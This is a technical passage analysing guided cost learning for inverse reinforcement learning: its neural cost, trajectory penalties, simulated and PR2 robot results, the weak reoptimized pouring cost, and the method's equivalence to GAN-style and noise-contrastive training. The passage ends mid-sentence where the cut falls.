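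Each unit of the network computes max(z, 0), where z is a weighted sum of its inputs. In the simulated tasks, the network had two hidden layers of 24 to 52 units and produced 20 or 100 features. For a navigation task with four state dimensions, a network with two layers of 40 units and 20 features has 2,660 parameters. A and b add 420 if A is square, which agrees with the total of about 3,000 reported by Finn and colleagues. The largest cost function, for peg insertion, had about 16,000 parameters. The demonstrations for that task were 20 trajectories of 100 steps each, or 2,000 recorded states.

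This form suits the policy optimizer, which uses a quadratic approximation of the cost. The max(z, 0) units divide the state space into regions, and within each region the features are linear in the state. The cost there is a sum of squares of linear functions, so it is exactly quadratic and never curves downward. Negative curvature, which would force the optimizer to take smaller steps, can occur only where two regions meet. The cost as a whole can still have many local minima.

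The loss can still fall without limit when the cost is a sum of squares, even though that cost cannot be negative either. The likelihood depends on the gap between the costs of the demonstrations and the samples, and the cost of the samples can rise without limit while the cost of the demonstrations stays near zero. The program therefore still has to include the demonstrations in the sample set.

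Since many costs fit the same demonstrations, the starting point of training matters. Finn and colleagues prefer simple costs, and they initialize f_θ so that it passes its input through unchanged. A unit that computes max(z, 0) cannot output a negative number, so each state variable x gets two units, one for x and one for −x. When x is −3, these units output 0 and 3, and a later layer can recover −3 by subtraction. The remaining layers start as identity matrices, so training begins with a roughly quadratic cost on the raw state. This requires hidden layers about twice as wide as the input, so the peg task, with 26 state dimensions, uses layers of 52 units. Finn and colleagues report that this initialization improved the generalization of the learned cost, but they give no figures.

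### Two penalties on how the cost changes over time

The likelihood depends only on the total cost of a trajectory. Step costs of 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 and step costs of 0, 0, 0, 0, 30 both add up to 30, so the maximum-entropy model gives the trajectory the same probability in either case. But they affect a policy optimizer differently, because a steadily falling cost guides it long before the end of the movement.

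Earlier methods dealt with such ambiguity by penalizing large parameters. Finn and colleagues consider this often insufficient for a neural network, since a small change in one parameter can alter the cost far more than a large change in another. They penalize the behavior of the cost along each trajectory instead. One penalty, which they call local constant rate, applies to demonstrations and samples alike:

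g_lcr(τ) = Σ [(c_θ(x_{t+1}) − c_θ(x_t)) − (c_θ(x_t) − c_θ(x_{t−1}))]².

Each bracket contains the change in cost over one step minus the change over the previous step, so the penalty is zero when the cost rises or falls at a steady rate. For example, the penalty is zero for the sequence 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 and 900 for the sequence 0, 0, 0, 0, 30. A five-unit dip at a single time step in an otherwise flat cost gives a penalty of 25 + 100 + 25 = 150. Overfitted costs often contain such sharp dips, and Finn and colleagues add the penalty partly to make the cost easier to reoptimize, meaning to train a new policy on it from scratch.

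The other penalty applies only to demonstrations. It assumes that someone who is trying to reach a target state makes steady progress:

g_mono(τ) = Σ [max(0, c_θ(x_t) − c_θ(x_{t−1}) − 1)]².

Finn and colleagues describe this as encouraging the cost to decrease strictly at every step, but the printed formula is weaker. A cost that rises by one unit per step incurs no penalty, and a rise of three units incurs a penalty of (3 − 1)² = 4. With a plus sign before the 1, the formula would match the description, because the penalty would be zero only if the cost fell by at least one unit at every step.

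The network can learn a measure of progress that keeps improving even while the distance to the goal grows, as it does on a detour around an obstacle. Finn and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption of steady progress does not always hold perfectly.

Both penalties compare only successive states within a single trajectory, so lowering the cost by the same amount at every state of a demonstration leaves them unchanged. The network can therefore still learn a narrow region of low cost around each demonstrated path, where the cost changes smoothly along the path but rises steeply to either side. The cost a few centimeters away from the path may be meaningless. This follows from the formulas and is one plausible source of the later problems in the robot experiments.

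Finn and colleagues tested the penalties by leaving out one at a time in the reaching and peg-insertion tasks. They averaged the distance to the target over four runs from four different initial conditions. Leaving out the local-constant-rate penalty made the results significantly worse in all four task settings, and the arm no longer got the peg into the hole. Leaving out the monotonic penalty made them worse in three of the four. The test measured the learned trajectories, so it does not show whether the penalties also make the finished cost easier to reoptimize. It also did not include a run with the ordinary penalty on parameter size, so it does not show how much better the new penalties are than the old one.

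### The simulated tasks

The main comparison with earlier methods used three tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo.

| Task | State dimensions | Main difficulty | Demonstrations, according to the appendix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a point in a plane | 4 | Obstacles require a complicated cost, though the dynamics are linear | 40, from 32 starting positions |
| Reaching with a three-link arm | 10 | Obstacles and the dynamics of the arm | 20, from 12 starting poses |
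| Peg insertion with a seven-joint arm | 26 | Contact between the peg and the table | 20, under 16 conditions |

Finn and colleagues report different numbers of demonstrations in the main text and the appendix. For the simulated tasks, the numbers are 20 to 32 in the main text and 40, 20 and 20 in the appendix. The 32 may be the number of starting positions in the navigation task. For the two physical robot tasks, they are 25 to 30 in the main text and 20 and 30 in the appendix. The discrepancy hardly affects the comparison between methods, but it matters to anyone who wants to know how few demonstrations are enough.

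A program generated the simulated demonstrations. Finn and colleagues wrote down a true cost for each task and optimized a policy for it with Levine and Abbeel's method. Peg insertion needed a fairly complex cost to reach the required precision:

w·d² + v·log(d² + α),

where d measures how far the peg's two tips are from where they should end up, and w, v and α are constants. The squared term barely distinguishes an error of two millimeters from an error of one. The logarithm falls by about 1.39 every time d halves, as long as d² is much larger than α, so the policy still gains by being more precise. Since guided cost learning trains its controller with the same optimizer, it could in principle reproduce such demonstrations closely. Human demonstrations offer no such assurance.

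Finn and colleagues compared guided cost learning with path integral and relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the only earlier methods they knew of that could handle unknown dynamics. They extended both baselines from linear costs to neural networks, so that a difference in results would not simply reflect guided cost learning's more flexible cost function.

The baselines also needed background samples to estimate the partition function. These came either from a controller that moved randomly around the initial state or from a linear-Gaussian controller fitted to the demonstrations. The fitted controller varies about as much as the demonstrations do. After learning a cost from the samples, each baseline used further runs to train a policy on it, and the comparison does not count those runs. Guided cost learning used the same runs to learn both the cost and the policy, so this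 count favored the baselines.

Finn and colleagues evaluated every method from four arbitrarily chosen test states and averaged the results over four runs of cost learning. In the peg task, the hole was 0.1 meters deep, so a final distance of more than 0.1 meters meant the peg had not gone in. Guided cost learning could generally handle harder tasks than the baselines could. Giving the baselines more samples did not generally improve their results. Finn and colleagues attribute this to the samples all coming from the same distribution.

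Suppose, for example, that a fixed controller produces some kind of trajectory once in a million runs, and the current cost function wrongly scores such trajectories as excellent. Going from 20 runs to 100 raises the chance of seeing one from 0.002 percent to 0.01 percent, so the error will almost certainly remain. Guided cost learning instead moves the controller toward trajectories that the current cost function scores well, so its next few runs are likely to expose the error.

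The simulated comparison, however, does not show whether a better result comes from a better cost or from training the controller and cost together. The baselines had to train a policy on a finished cost, while guided cost learning trained its controller as the cost changed. The experiments on a physical robot partly distinguish between these two explanations.

### Placing a dish and pouring almonds

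In the physical experiments, Finn and colleagues used one seven-joint arm of a PR2 research robot under direct torque control. People demonstrated the tasks by guiding the arm by hand. The researchers compared guided cost learning with relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the better baseline in simulation. They gave the baseline a neural network cost and the same penalties, and started both methods from a controller fitted to the demonstrations.

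In one task the robot had to place a plate gently into a particular slot of a dish rack. Demonstrations covered nine positions along a 43-centimeter rack, and the robot learned on a tenth position among them. The cost function received the positions of three points on the gripper relative to their target, and their velocities. A trial succeeded if the plate was in the correct slot and unbroken at the end. Finn and colleagues also tried writing a cost for this task by hand, but it produced a fast, aggressive motion that cracked one of the plates.

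In the other task, the robot had to pour almonds from one cup into another, keeping its cup upright until it reached the target. The target cup was in a different place in each of the 30 demonstrations, within a rectangle of 28 by 13 centimeters. The robot wasn't given the cup's position and had to infer it from camera images, which an autoencoder reduced to two feature points. An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress its input and reconstruct it, and this one was trained on 3,000 images recorded during the demonstrations.

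| Task and cost function | Method | Success rate | Runs used for cost learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dish, neural network | Relative entropy method | 0% | 100 |
| Dish, neural network | Guided cost learning, learned policy | 100% | 90 |
| Dish, neural network | Guided cost learning, reoptimized cost | 100% | 90 |
| Pouring, neural network | Relative entropy method | 10% | 150 and 150 |
| Pouring, neural network | Guided cost learning, learned policy | 84.7% | 75 and 130 |
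| Pouring, neural network | Guided cost learning, reoptimized cost | 34% | 75 and 130 |
| Pouring, affine | Relative entropy method | 0% | 150 |
| Pouring, affine | Guided cost learning, learned policy | 0% | 120 |

The counts leave out any runs that trained a policy on a finished cost function. Finn and colleagues averaged the pouring results over two positions of the target cup, and the paired numbers presumably correspond to those positions.

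"Success rate" means different things in the two tasks. For pouring, Finn and colleagues put 15 almonds in the robot's cup and measured the percentage that landed in the target cup. The rate is therefore the average share of almonds transferred, not the share of pours that went well. A rate of 84.7 percent means that about 12.7 of the 15 almonds arrived on average, and a rate of 34 percent means about five.

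"Guided cost learning" does not report the number of trials. If both cup positions had the same number of pours, an average that rounds to 84.7 percent requires at least ten pours in total. The perfect scores for the dish could come from a similar number of attempts. A robot with a true success rate of 74 percent would still have a 5 percent chance of succeeding in ten out of ten attempts. A sample that small would be enough to support the contrast between 0 and 100 percent, but too small to show how reliable the robot is.

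The rows labeled "affine" give the results without a neural network. The affine cost uses the same formula with the raw state x_t in place of the features, which makes it quadratic in the state. With it, no almonds reached the cup under either method. A simplified version of the task suggests why. Suppose the state consists only of the distance to the target cup and the tilt of the held cup. The tilt should stay at zero until the distance is zero and then increase to, say, 120 degrees. Under a quadratic cost, the tilt with the lowest cost is a straight-line function of the distance. If that function gives 0 degrees at 30 centimeters and 120 degrees at the target, it gives 60 degrees halfway, and the almonds land on the table.

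In the dish task, a more flexible cost function was not enough by itself. The relative entropy method also used a neural network and had slightly more runs than guided cost learning, but it never placed the plate correctly. New policies trained on the fixed cost function from guided cost learning placed it correctly every time. This success can't be a side effect of joint training, so guided cost learning learned a better cost function than the baseline did.

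### The policy worked where the cost did not

The pouring results are less encouraging for anyone who wants to reuse the learned cost function. The controller trained together with the cost delivered about 13 of 15 almonds, while new policies trained on the finished cost delivered about five. The relative entropy method delivered only one or two, so the learned cost contained some useful information, but not enough to teach a new policy to pour well.

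Finn and colleagues therefore conclude that a user can learn from demonstrations by keeping the policy and discarding the cost function. For a new position of the cup, they found that running the whole method again usually succeeded more often than reusing a cost from an earlier run. Used this way, the method can imitate an expert, but it gives up much of the original reason for inferring a cost, which was to handle situations the expert never demonstrated.

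The paper's explanation is that the demonstrations cover only a small part of the ways a task can vary. When the robot practices on a new instance, its own runs provide information about what separates success from failure there, and this improves the cost. This information cannot improve a cost that is no longer being updated. The paper also calls the learned cost local, because the samples lie along the paths that the successive controllers took and nothing constrains the cost elsewhere.

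A policy can succeed with such a cost because joint training corrects errors in the cost as they start to affect the policy. Suppose the current cost wrongly favors tilting the cup early. The controller begins to tilt early, its runs enter the sample pool, and the next update raises their cost. The cost therefore only has to be accurate for behavior near the current controller's. Once the cost is frozen, a new policy that finds a similar error elsewhere will settle on it, because no further update corrects it.

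The inputs to the cost can help explain why the dish task did not have the same problem. The dish cost received the position of the gripper relative to the target slot. If the target and gripper move together along the rack, these inputs stay the same, so a cost that is accurate near one slot is accurate near all of them. In the pouring task, the cost function received the position of the cup only through the visual feature points, and the network had to learn from 30 demonstrations how those points relate to the position of the gripper. The perfect score for the reoptimized dish cost is therefore little evidence of how well a cost works when the target's location must be inferred.

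Finn and colleagues stress that earlier sample-based methods share this problem, since none learned a cost that worked globally on these tasks. As a remedy, they suggest training policies on one new instance after another until the accumulated runs cover enough of the state space to determine the cost.

### Retraining in the same environment

Both the policy and the cup positions were new when success fell from 84.7 to 34 percent. The cost might have failed because the cup had moved, or it might have failed to train a new policy even at the original positions. Later experiments with related methods show that a new policy alone can cause failure.

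Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024), in *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*, used simulated robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark. They split the reward into a known part for completing the task and an unknown part for how the arm should behave meanwhile, such as moving a point on the arm at a given speed. Their method learned the unknown part from 60,000 expert trajectories. The agent trained alongside the reward picked up the desired speed, but a new agent trained from scratch on the finished reward did not, even though the task and the target were the same. The new agent still completed the task every time because it also received the known part of the reward.

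This result complicates the explanation from 2016. A shortage of demonstrations can hardly explain why the reward failed with 60,000 expert trajectories on an unchanged task. Which states the learning agent has visited, and when, also seems to matter. Glazer and colleagues did get a reward that was useful for training new agents when they learned one shared reward from several tasks at once, which is close to the remedy Finn and colleagues had proposed.

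In *EvIL*, Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024) found the same failure on continuous control tasks. Rewards from modern inverse reinforcement learning algorithms often produced policies far weaker than the expert, even in the environment where the demonstrations came from. They trace this to the size of the policy updates. A classical method has already trained a good policy on the reward it returns. Modern methods improve the policy only a little after each change to the reward, and they never train a policy on the final reward alone.

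Guided cost learning resembles the modern methods in this respect. It takes only one policy step per cost update, which makes it practical on a physical robot but removes a check on the finished cost function. Sapora and colleagues restore part of the check by occasionally replacing the policy with a fresh one during training. Their combination of these resets with an ensemble of reward networks and a more stable loss function made retraining more effective.

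They also point to another possible problem, a reward that is correct but hard to learn from. Suppose we assign any number Φ(s) to each state s and add Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a whole trajectory these additions cancel, except for the values at the two ends, which a correction at the last step can remove. The best policy stays the same, but the time needed to find it can change enormously. The loss in inverse reinforcement learning depends only on a trajectory's total reward, so it doesn't favor the version that is easier to learn from. Finn and colleagues' penalties, however, favor costs that fall steadily along a demonstration. The pouring cost was trained with both penalties, so its failure seems less likely to come from how the cost was spread along the trajectory than from errors in states the samples did not reach, though the published results don't settle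 the question.

Failures of this kind also occur outside inverse reinforcement learning. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied rewards learned from people's preferences between trajectories. They call it a relearning failure when such a reward cannot train a new policy, and they argue that these failures can go unnoticed because researchers usually test only the policy trained alongside the reward. The severity of the failures depended on the design of the reward model and on which trajectories were in the data.

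Retraining sometimes works. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a method that starts from a hand-written reward and learns a correction to it from feedback. It reports that new policies trained on the repaired rewards generally did well, even from new random starting points and with longer training. The exception was a glucose-monitoring task, where the policy got worse when training ran for many more steps than the repair had used. A hand-written reward covers the whole state space from the start, which may be why these rewards held up better than ones learned entirely from data.

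None of these four studies tested guided cost learning itself. Its sample pool keeps the runs of every earlier controller, including the poor early ones, which could make its learned cost functions more robust than those of methods that discard old runs. The direct evidence about guided cost learning on a physical robot is still one success with a dish and one failure with almonds.

Finn's later teaching slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list the difficulty of evaluating a learned reward among the field's challenges. The 2016 paper was unusually informative on this point because it reported results for the policy and the reoptimized cost separately. If it had reported only the policy's result, pouring would have looked like a clear success.

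### What the conference reviewers doubted

Three anonymous reviewers assessed the paper by Finn and colleagues for the 2016 International Conference on Machine Learning, which accepted it. One found the empirical evaluation convincing and considered the paper the first to unify several existing ideas. The most critical reviewer thought it lacked scientific novelty because others had already studied each of its components. This reviewer would have preferred to see it at a robotics conference.

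That reviewer mainly asked whether policy learning was necessary, or whether an older method would do if a neural network replaced its linear cost. The published comparisons test almost exactly this, because the older methods in them used neural costs, both in simulation and on the robot. They did worse than guided cost learning. In the dish task, the reoptimization result shows that the difference in performance came from the cost and not only from the policy.

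Relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning uses a fixed sampler, but its model also measures the expert against a baseline policy, so comparing it with guided cost learning doesn't isolate the effect of adapting the sampler. A cleaner test would have run guided cost learning with the policy step switched off and everything else unchanged. The robot results also omit the initial controller, which roughly tracked the average demonstration, and a policy that directly copies the demonstrated actions. Without those figures, we can't tell how much of the 84.7 percent came from inferring a cost and how much simpler imitation would have achieved.

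The same reviewer doubted the claim that a policy remains usable when its cost fails, and asked for a scientific justification and similar results on other problems. Finn and colleagues offered their account of local costs as a hypothesis and did not test it separately. Later work on retraining covers other problems. Glazer and colleagues' agents, in particular, show the same pattern, in which the policy is good but the reward cannot train another one.

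Another reviewer wondered whether alternating between updating the cost and the policy could get stuck in a local optimum. The reviewer also noticed that starting from a controller fitted to the demonstrations seemed to give less variable results than starting from a random one, but settled at a higher cost. This may be because the fitted controller produces sensible runs from the beginning but explores few alternatives, so the cost function gets little training on them. The reviewer also asked for a better description of the baselines and an explanation of the "n/a" entries for the relative entropy method. The published table has numbers for that method in every comparison.

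The remaining reviewer liked the two penalties, which could be useful in other algorithms, but objected to the word "deep" in the title. The networks had only two hidden layers and few parameters by the standards of the time, so it was unclear whether the gradient would work for larger ones. The version Finn and colleagues published in June 2016 kept the word in its subtitle, and its experiments use at most two hidden layers.

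Finn and colleagues made one attempt to use a much larger input, learning costs directly from camera pixels, but it failed because they found the problem too underdetermined. They suspect overfitting, because images from demonstrations look very different from images of the robot's own runs, especially when a person guides the arm by hand. A network could assign a low cost to any image with a human hand in it, which would separate demonstrations from samples almost perfectly but would not help the robot learn to pour. As a possible solution, they suggest computer vision techniques that force a network to represent images from two sources in similar ways. For the pouring task, they avoided the problem by replacing the image with the autoencoder's two feature points. The positions and velocities of these points added only eight numbers per time step to the cost function's other input, the position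 and velocity of the gripper.

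## Guided cost learning as a generative adversarial network

Guided cost learning lowers the cost of demonstrations and raises the cost of the controller's own runs, so it resembles training a classifier to tell the two apart. Finn and colleagues proved in their paper on generative adversarial networks that one version of the method trains exactly such a classifier.

A generative adversarial network (GAN), introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014), is a pair of neural networks that train against each other. The generator turns random noise into samples, such as images. The discriminator receives a mixture of real examples and generated samples, and outputs the probability D that its input is real. Training alternates between improving the discriminator's classifications and changing the generator to raise D on its samples. If real examples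 have density p and generated ones density q, the best D for a given input maximizes p·log D + q·log(1 − D), which gives D = p/(p + q). An input three times as common among real examples as among generated ones should get D = 0.75. When the densities match, the best D is ½ everywhere. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) notes that the best discriminator captures the ratio of the two densities even though the network has access to neither.

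### A discriminator that contains the cost

In guided cost learning, the program does have access to q, because it knows how likely the policy was to choose each action. Finn and colleagues therefore fill in q and let the network supply only the other density, in its maximum-entropy form:

D(τ) = p_θ(τ) / (p_θ(τ) + q(τ)), where p_θ(τ) = exp(−c_θ(τ)) / Z.

(From here on, D is the discriminator's output and no longer the environment's share of a trajectory's probability.) The log odds that a trajectory is a demonstration are

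log[D/(1 − D)] = −c_θ(τ) − log q(τ) − log Z.

An ordinary classifier computes its log odds as a network's output plus a trainable constant, called the bias. Here the bias is −log Z, so the discriminator can learn Z like any other parameter. If p_θ and q both include the environment's transition probabilities, these cancel in the log odds, as they did in the importance weights.

In an ordinary GAN, the best discriminator changes whenever the generator does, whereas with this form the best cost is the one for which p_θ equals the expert's density, regardless of the policy. Finn and colleagues suggest that this could make training much more stable, but their paper contains no experiments.

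### The trained bias estimates Z

The discriminator trains on equal numbers of demonstrations and policy samples, and its loss is

L_D = E_p[−log D] + E_q[−log(1 − D)],

where E_p averages over the expert's trajectories and E_q over the policy's. Let μ = ½p + ½q be the density of the pooled trajectories, and let μ̃ = ½p_θ + ½q be the same mixture with the model in place of the expert's unknown density. Then D = p_θ/(2μ̃) and 1 − D = q/(2μ̃), so

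L_D = log Z + E_p[c_θ] − E_q[log q] + 2E_μ[log μ̃] + 2 log 2.

Z appears in the first term and inside μ̃. Setting the derivative with respect to Z to zero gives

1/Z = E_μ[exp(−c_θ)/μ̃] / Z²,

Z = E_μ[exp(−c_θ)/μ̃].

The right-hand side is an importance-sampling estimate of the partition function, with the mixture density μ̃ in the denominator of the weights. Since μ̃ also depends on Z, the equation defines Z only implicitly, but it has a single solution. Dividing both sides by Z shows that the average of D over the pool must be ½, the actual share of demonstrations.

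Even with unlimited data, this estimate is exact only if μ̃ equals μ, which generally requires the model to match the expert. Suppose the expert takes trajectories A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, their current costs are 1, 2 and 4, and the policy picks each one third of the time. The discriminator's bias term then settles at a value that gives a Z of 0.46 instead of the true 0.52, an error that disappears once the costs fit the expert.

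### The discriminator and the likelihood have the same gradient

Only E_p[c_θ] and μ̃ depend on θ, so

dL_D/dθ = E_p[dc_θ/dθ] − E_μ[(p_θ/μ̃) · dc_θ/dθ].

The maximum-entropy loss, estimated from the same pool, is

L = E_p[c_θ] + log E_μ[exp(−c_θ)/μ̃].

Its derivative, with μ̃ held constant, is

dL/dθ = E_p[dc_θ/dθ] − E_μ[(exp(−c_θ)/μ̃) · dc_θ/dθ] / E_μ[exp(−c_θ)/μ̃].

The last denominator is Z by the previous result, and exp(−c_θ)/Z is p_θ, so the two gradients are identical.

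The two losses give identical gradient estimates, but these can differ from the exact likelihood gradient. The table continues the example by listing the derivative of each loss with respect to each trajectory's cost.

| Trajectory | D | Exact gradient | Discriminator's gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | −0.105 | −0.058 |
| B | 0.47 | 0.041 | 0.004 |
| C | 0.11 | 0.065 | 0.054 |

Each entry of the discriminator's gradient has the same sign as the corresponding entry of the exact gradient, but a different size. If the policy matched the current model, D would be ½ everywhere and each entry would be half the exact value. *On distinguishability criteria for estimating generative models* (Goodfellow, 2014) proves this in general and notes that the learning rate can absorb the factor of one half. With the policy matching the model, the discriminator's loss would be 2 log 2, or about 1.39,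 however badly the cost fitted the expert, so a steady loss is not evidence of a good cost.

### The policy's loss is cost minus entropy

Goodfellow and colleagues gave two possible losses for the generator. The original one, log(1 − D), barely changes when the discriminator confidently rejects a sample. The alternative, −log D, gives a much stronger gradient early in training. Finn and colleagues add the two:

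E_q[log(1 − D) − log D] = E_q[log q − log p_θ] = KL(q||p_θ).

This is the divergence that guided cost learning already minimizes when it trains its policy. It equals expected cost minus entropy plus log Z, and log Z is fixed during this training. Gleave and Toyer consider it reasonable to add the two losses, log(1 − D) and −log D, because both have the same solution. Their sum is the negative of the log odds, so it doesn't flatten out when D is near zero. Log odds of −40 and −39 give losses of 40 and 39, whereas log(1 − D) would be almost zero for both.

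### Bounded weights and fading gradients

The factor p_θ/μ̃ in the discriminator's gradient equals 2D, so every weight lies between 0 and 2, and no single trajectory can dominate the estimate. This bound holds throughout training because the denominator includes the model's own density. Mixing in demonstrations with their true density guarantees the bound only once the model matches the expert. If the model makes a trajectory 1,000 times as likely as the policy does, its ordinary normalized weight is 1,000, but its weight in this gradient is 1.998.

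Splitting the pool into its two halves gives

dL_D/dθ = E_p[(1 − D) · dc_θ/dθ] − E_q[D · dc_θ/dθ].

Like clipping, the bound weakens the correction when the model wrongly favors something the expert avoids. Suppose the model gives half its probability to a route that the expert never takes and the policy takes once in 1,000 runs. The exact derivative with respect to that route's cost is −0.5, but the discriminator's is at most 0.001 in size. Ordinary importance weights would give the right value on average, because the rare run would have a weight of 500.

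The gradient can also nearly vanish when demonstrations and samples are easy to tell apart, because D is then close to 1 on the demonstrations and close to 0 on the samples, which makes both terms tiny. Suppose a trajectory consists of 100 independent Gaussian steps with standard deviation 1, whose mean is 1 for the expert, 0.8 under the current model and 0 for the policy. With the best bias, typical log odds are 40 for a demonstration and −40 for a sample. The factors 1 − D and D are then about 4 × 10^−18, so there is almost no gradient even though the model's mean is wrong by a fifth of a standard deviation at every step. This bias also makes the trained Z about 3,000 times too large.

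The length of the trajectory causes much of this problem, because log odds add up over the steps. With 10 steps instead of 100, typical log odds would be 4 and −4, and the factors would be about 0.018.

The policy's loss does not fade, so the policy can keep moving toward the current model. If the policy reached a mean of 0.8 in this example, D would be ½ everywhere and the cost would start to improve again. This recovery depends on the current cost moving the policy toward the demonstrations. Starting the policy from a controller fitted to the demonstrations, as in the robot experiments, also makes classification harder from the beginning.

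### What the proof covers

The proof assumes that the program can compute the policy's density, and it requires three other conditions. Z must be at its best value, which a program only approximates if it trains everything by small gradient steps. The importance weights must use the current model as the density of the demonstrations. The program must also treat the denominator μ̃ as a constant when it computes the likelihood gradient.

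Finn and colleagues justify the last condition by noting that μ̃ only supplies the weights for estimating a sum. Differentiating μ̃ would make the fit wrong. With Z held fixed, each term in the second average would gain a factor of 1 − D. When the expert, model and policy are identical, this factor is ½ and the gradient is ½E_p[dc_θ/dθ] instead of zero. Training would then keep lowering the cost of A, the most common trajectory, even after a perfect fit.

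In the robot experiments, Finn and colleagues used a fitted Gaussian for the demonstration density, which does not meet the proof's condition on that density. A weight can then exceed 2 wherever the model's density is much higher than the average density in the denominator. The proof therefore applies to a different variant of the method from the one used to place the dish and pour the almonds, and those results do not test the GAN version. Fu and colleagues later named the GAN version GAN-GCL and reported its first implementation, which performed poorly.

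### Noise-contrastive estimation

Learning a normalizing constant by classification predates GANs. Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2010) introduced it in *Noise-contrastive estimation* for statistical models whose partition function is too hard to compute. They draw noise from a fixed distribution with a known density q and train a classifier to separate the data from the noise. With equal amounts of data and noise, the classifier has the form p_θ/(p_θ + q), where p_θ is the model density and the normalizing constant is one of the parameters θ.

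Gutmann and Hyvärinen's longer paper, *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics* (2012), explains why maximum likelihood cannot learn the normalizing constant Z as a free parameter. The loss E_p[c_θ] + log Z would fall without limit as Z approached zero. In the classifier, a Z that is too small makes p_θ too large everywhere, so noise samples get too high a probability of being data and the loss rises. The paper also proves that, with unlimited data and a fully flexible model, the only optimum is the true density with the correct normalization, provided the noise has nonzero density wherever the data do.

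Estimating a model by classification can be less precise than exact maximum likelihood. For a model that is already normalized, with noise distributed like the data, the variance is twice that of maximum likelihood when there is one noise sample per data point, and 1.1 times when there are ten. But exact maximum likelihood isn't an option when Z is unknown. In the 2010 simulations, noise-contrastive estimation gave a better trade-off between accuracy and computation than several other methods, including maximum likelihood with an importance-sampled Z. *The Optimal Noise in Noise-Contrastive Learning Is Not What You Think* (2022) cites later work that also found noise-contrastive estimation better than importance sampling, but questions the common assumption that the best noise has the same distribution as the data.

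Noise very different from the data causes the fading problem described above. *Flow Contrastive Estimation of Energy-Based Models* (2019) says that it is particularly important for noise to be close to the data in high dimensions, since the model learns little about the structure of the data from an easy classification task. Goodfellow likewise reports that models trained against overly simple noise often underfit badly. Goodfellow's variant copies the current model after every update and uses the copy as the noise, which produces the half-sized likelihood gradient. Guided cost learning uses its trained policy to approximate noise drawn from the current model.

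*f-GAN* (2016) describes noise-contrastive estimation as a GAN with a fixed generator. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) explains that the model of the data is the generator in a GAN but part of the discriminator in noise-contrastive estimation. GAN-GCL learns a model of the expert in both the generator, which is the policy, and the discriminator, which contains the cost.

The consistency proof does not cover trajectories that neither the expert nor the policy produces. As Goodfellow and colleagues note for GANs, the discriminator need not be defined on such samples.

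### Energy-based models and some sign errors

The three proofs do not require τ to be a trajectory, so Finn and colleagues propose the same training for energy-based models of other data, with an energy E_θ(x) in place of the cost. An earlier method by Kim and Bengio also trained a generator alongside an energy function, but it did not use the generator's density to compute importance weights. Its estimate is therefore correct only once the generator samples from the energy-based model's distribution.

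Anyone implementing the proposal should check the signs. The section on energy-based models prints the loss with the wrong sign throughout, so minimizing it would raise the energy of real data. It also gives the discriminator's log odds as E_θ(x) − log q(x) plus a bias. The correct versions are

L = E_p[E_θ(x)] + log E_μ[exp(−E_θ(x))/μ̃(x)],

log odds = −E_θ(x) − log q(x) − log Z.

Fu and colleagues make a similar slip when they describe GAN-GCL. They write that the policy maximizes log(1 − D) − log D, but it should minimize this quantity. The algorithm they give for their own method has the correct sign.

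### Generative adversarial imitation learning

Ho and Ermon (2016) derived a similar algorithm differently in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*. They asked why a program should learn a cost if the user only wants a policy. They analyzed a two-stage procedure that first learns a cost by maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, with a penalty on the cost function, and then trains a policy on that cost. They proved that this procedure yields the same policy as directly optimizing a policy to bring its occupancy measure close to the expert's while keeping the policy's entropy high. The occupancy measure records how often a policy visits each combination of state and action, with later visits discounted. The penalty on the cost determines how the direct problem measures closeness.

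They chose a penalty that turns this measure into the performance of the best possible classifier, and the method minimizes

E_π[log D(s, a)] + E_expert[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(π)

over the policy π while maximizing it over D. The labels are the reverse of those above, so a D near 1 means that the state and action look like the learner's. The policy treats log D as its cost, which is lowest where its behavior looks most like the expert's. With the best classifier, the first two terms equal the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, up to a constant. This divergence compares each distribution with their average and is zero only when they are equal. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) still describes the method in these terms.

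Ho and Ermon's method worked well for obtaining a policy. They tested it on nine simulated control tasks, using demonstrations of about 50 state-action pairs each. On the harder tasks, it almost always reached at least 70 percent of expert performance. On a simulated humanoid, it matched the expert with every amount of data they tried, whereas directly copying the demonstrated actions never exceeded 60 percent of expert performance. Direct copying needed fewer demonstrations on one reaching task. The method needed about as much interaction with the environment as training the expert from the true cost.

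The discriminator is an unrestricted network with no separate cost term and no known density built in. It therefore learns only how the policy differs from the expert, and this difference disappears when imitation succeeds. The table shows the result in the three-trajectory world, with each trajectory treated as a single action.

| Trajectory | Probability under both expert and policy | Unrestricted D | Its cost, log D | Cost in the special discriminator |
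|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.69 | 1.51 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.69 | 2.20 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.69 | 3.30 |

The special discriminator also outputs ½ for every trajectory. Its log odds are then zero, so c_θ(τ) = −log q(τ) − log Z, and the cost still differs between the trajectories. With the unrestricted discriminator, training a new policy on log D would not favor A over C. Fu and colleagues therefore reject the unrestricted discriminator as a reward, and *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) does not count the method as full inverse reinforcement learning. With a positive λ, some differences in log D would remain to balance the policy's entropy bonus, but Ho and Ermon set λ to zero for every task except the reaching task.

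Even a perfectly trained cost from the special discriminator contains no information beyond what is already in the policy about trajectories that the policy and the expert produce. The cost can be more useful than the policy only if it also gives sensible values to trajectories that neither produced, and the proof of equivalence does not guarantee this.

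## Scoring single steps instead of whole trajectories

GAN-GCL classifies a whole trajectory at once, so its gradient nearly vanishes when demonstrations and samples are easy to tell apart. Fu and colleagues attribute the method's poor results to the high variance of estimates over entire trajectories. Their alternative, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), classifies one step at a time with the discriminator

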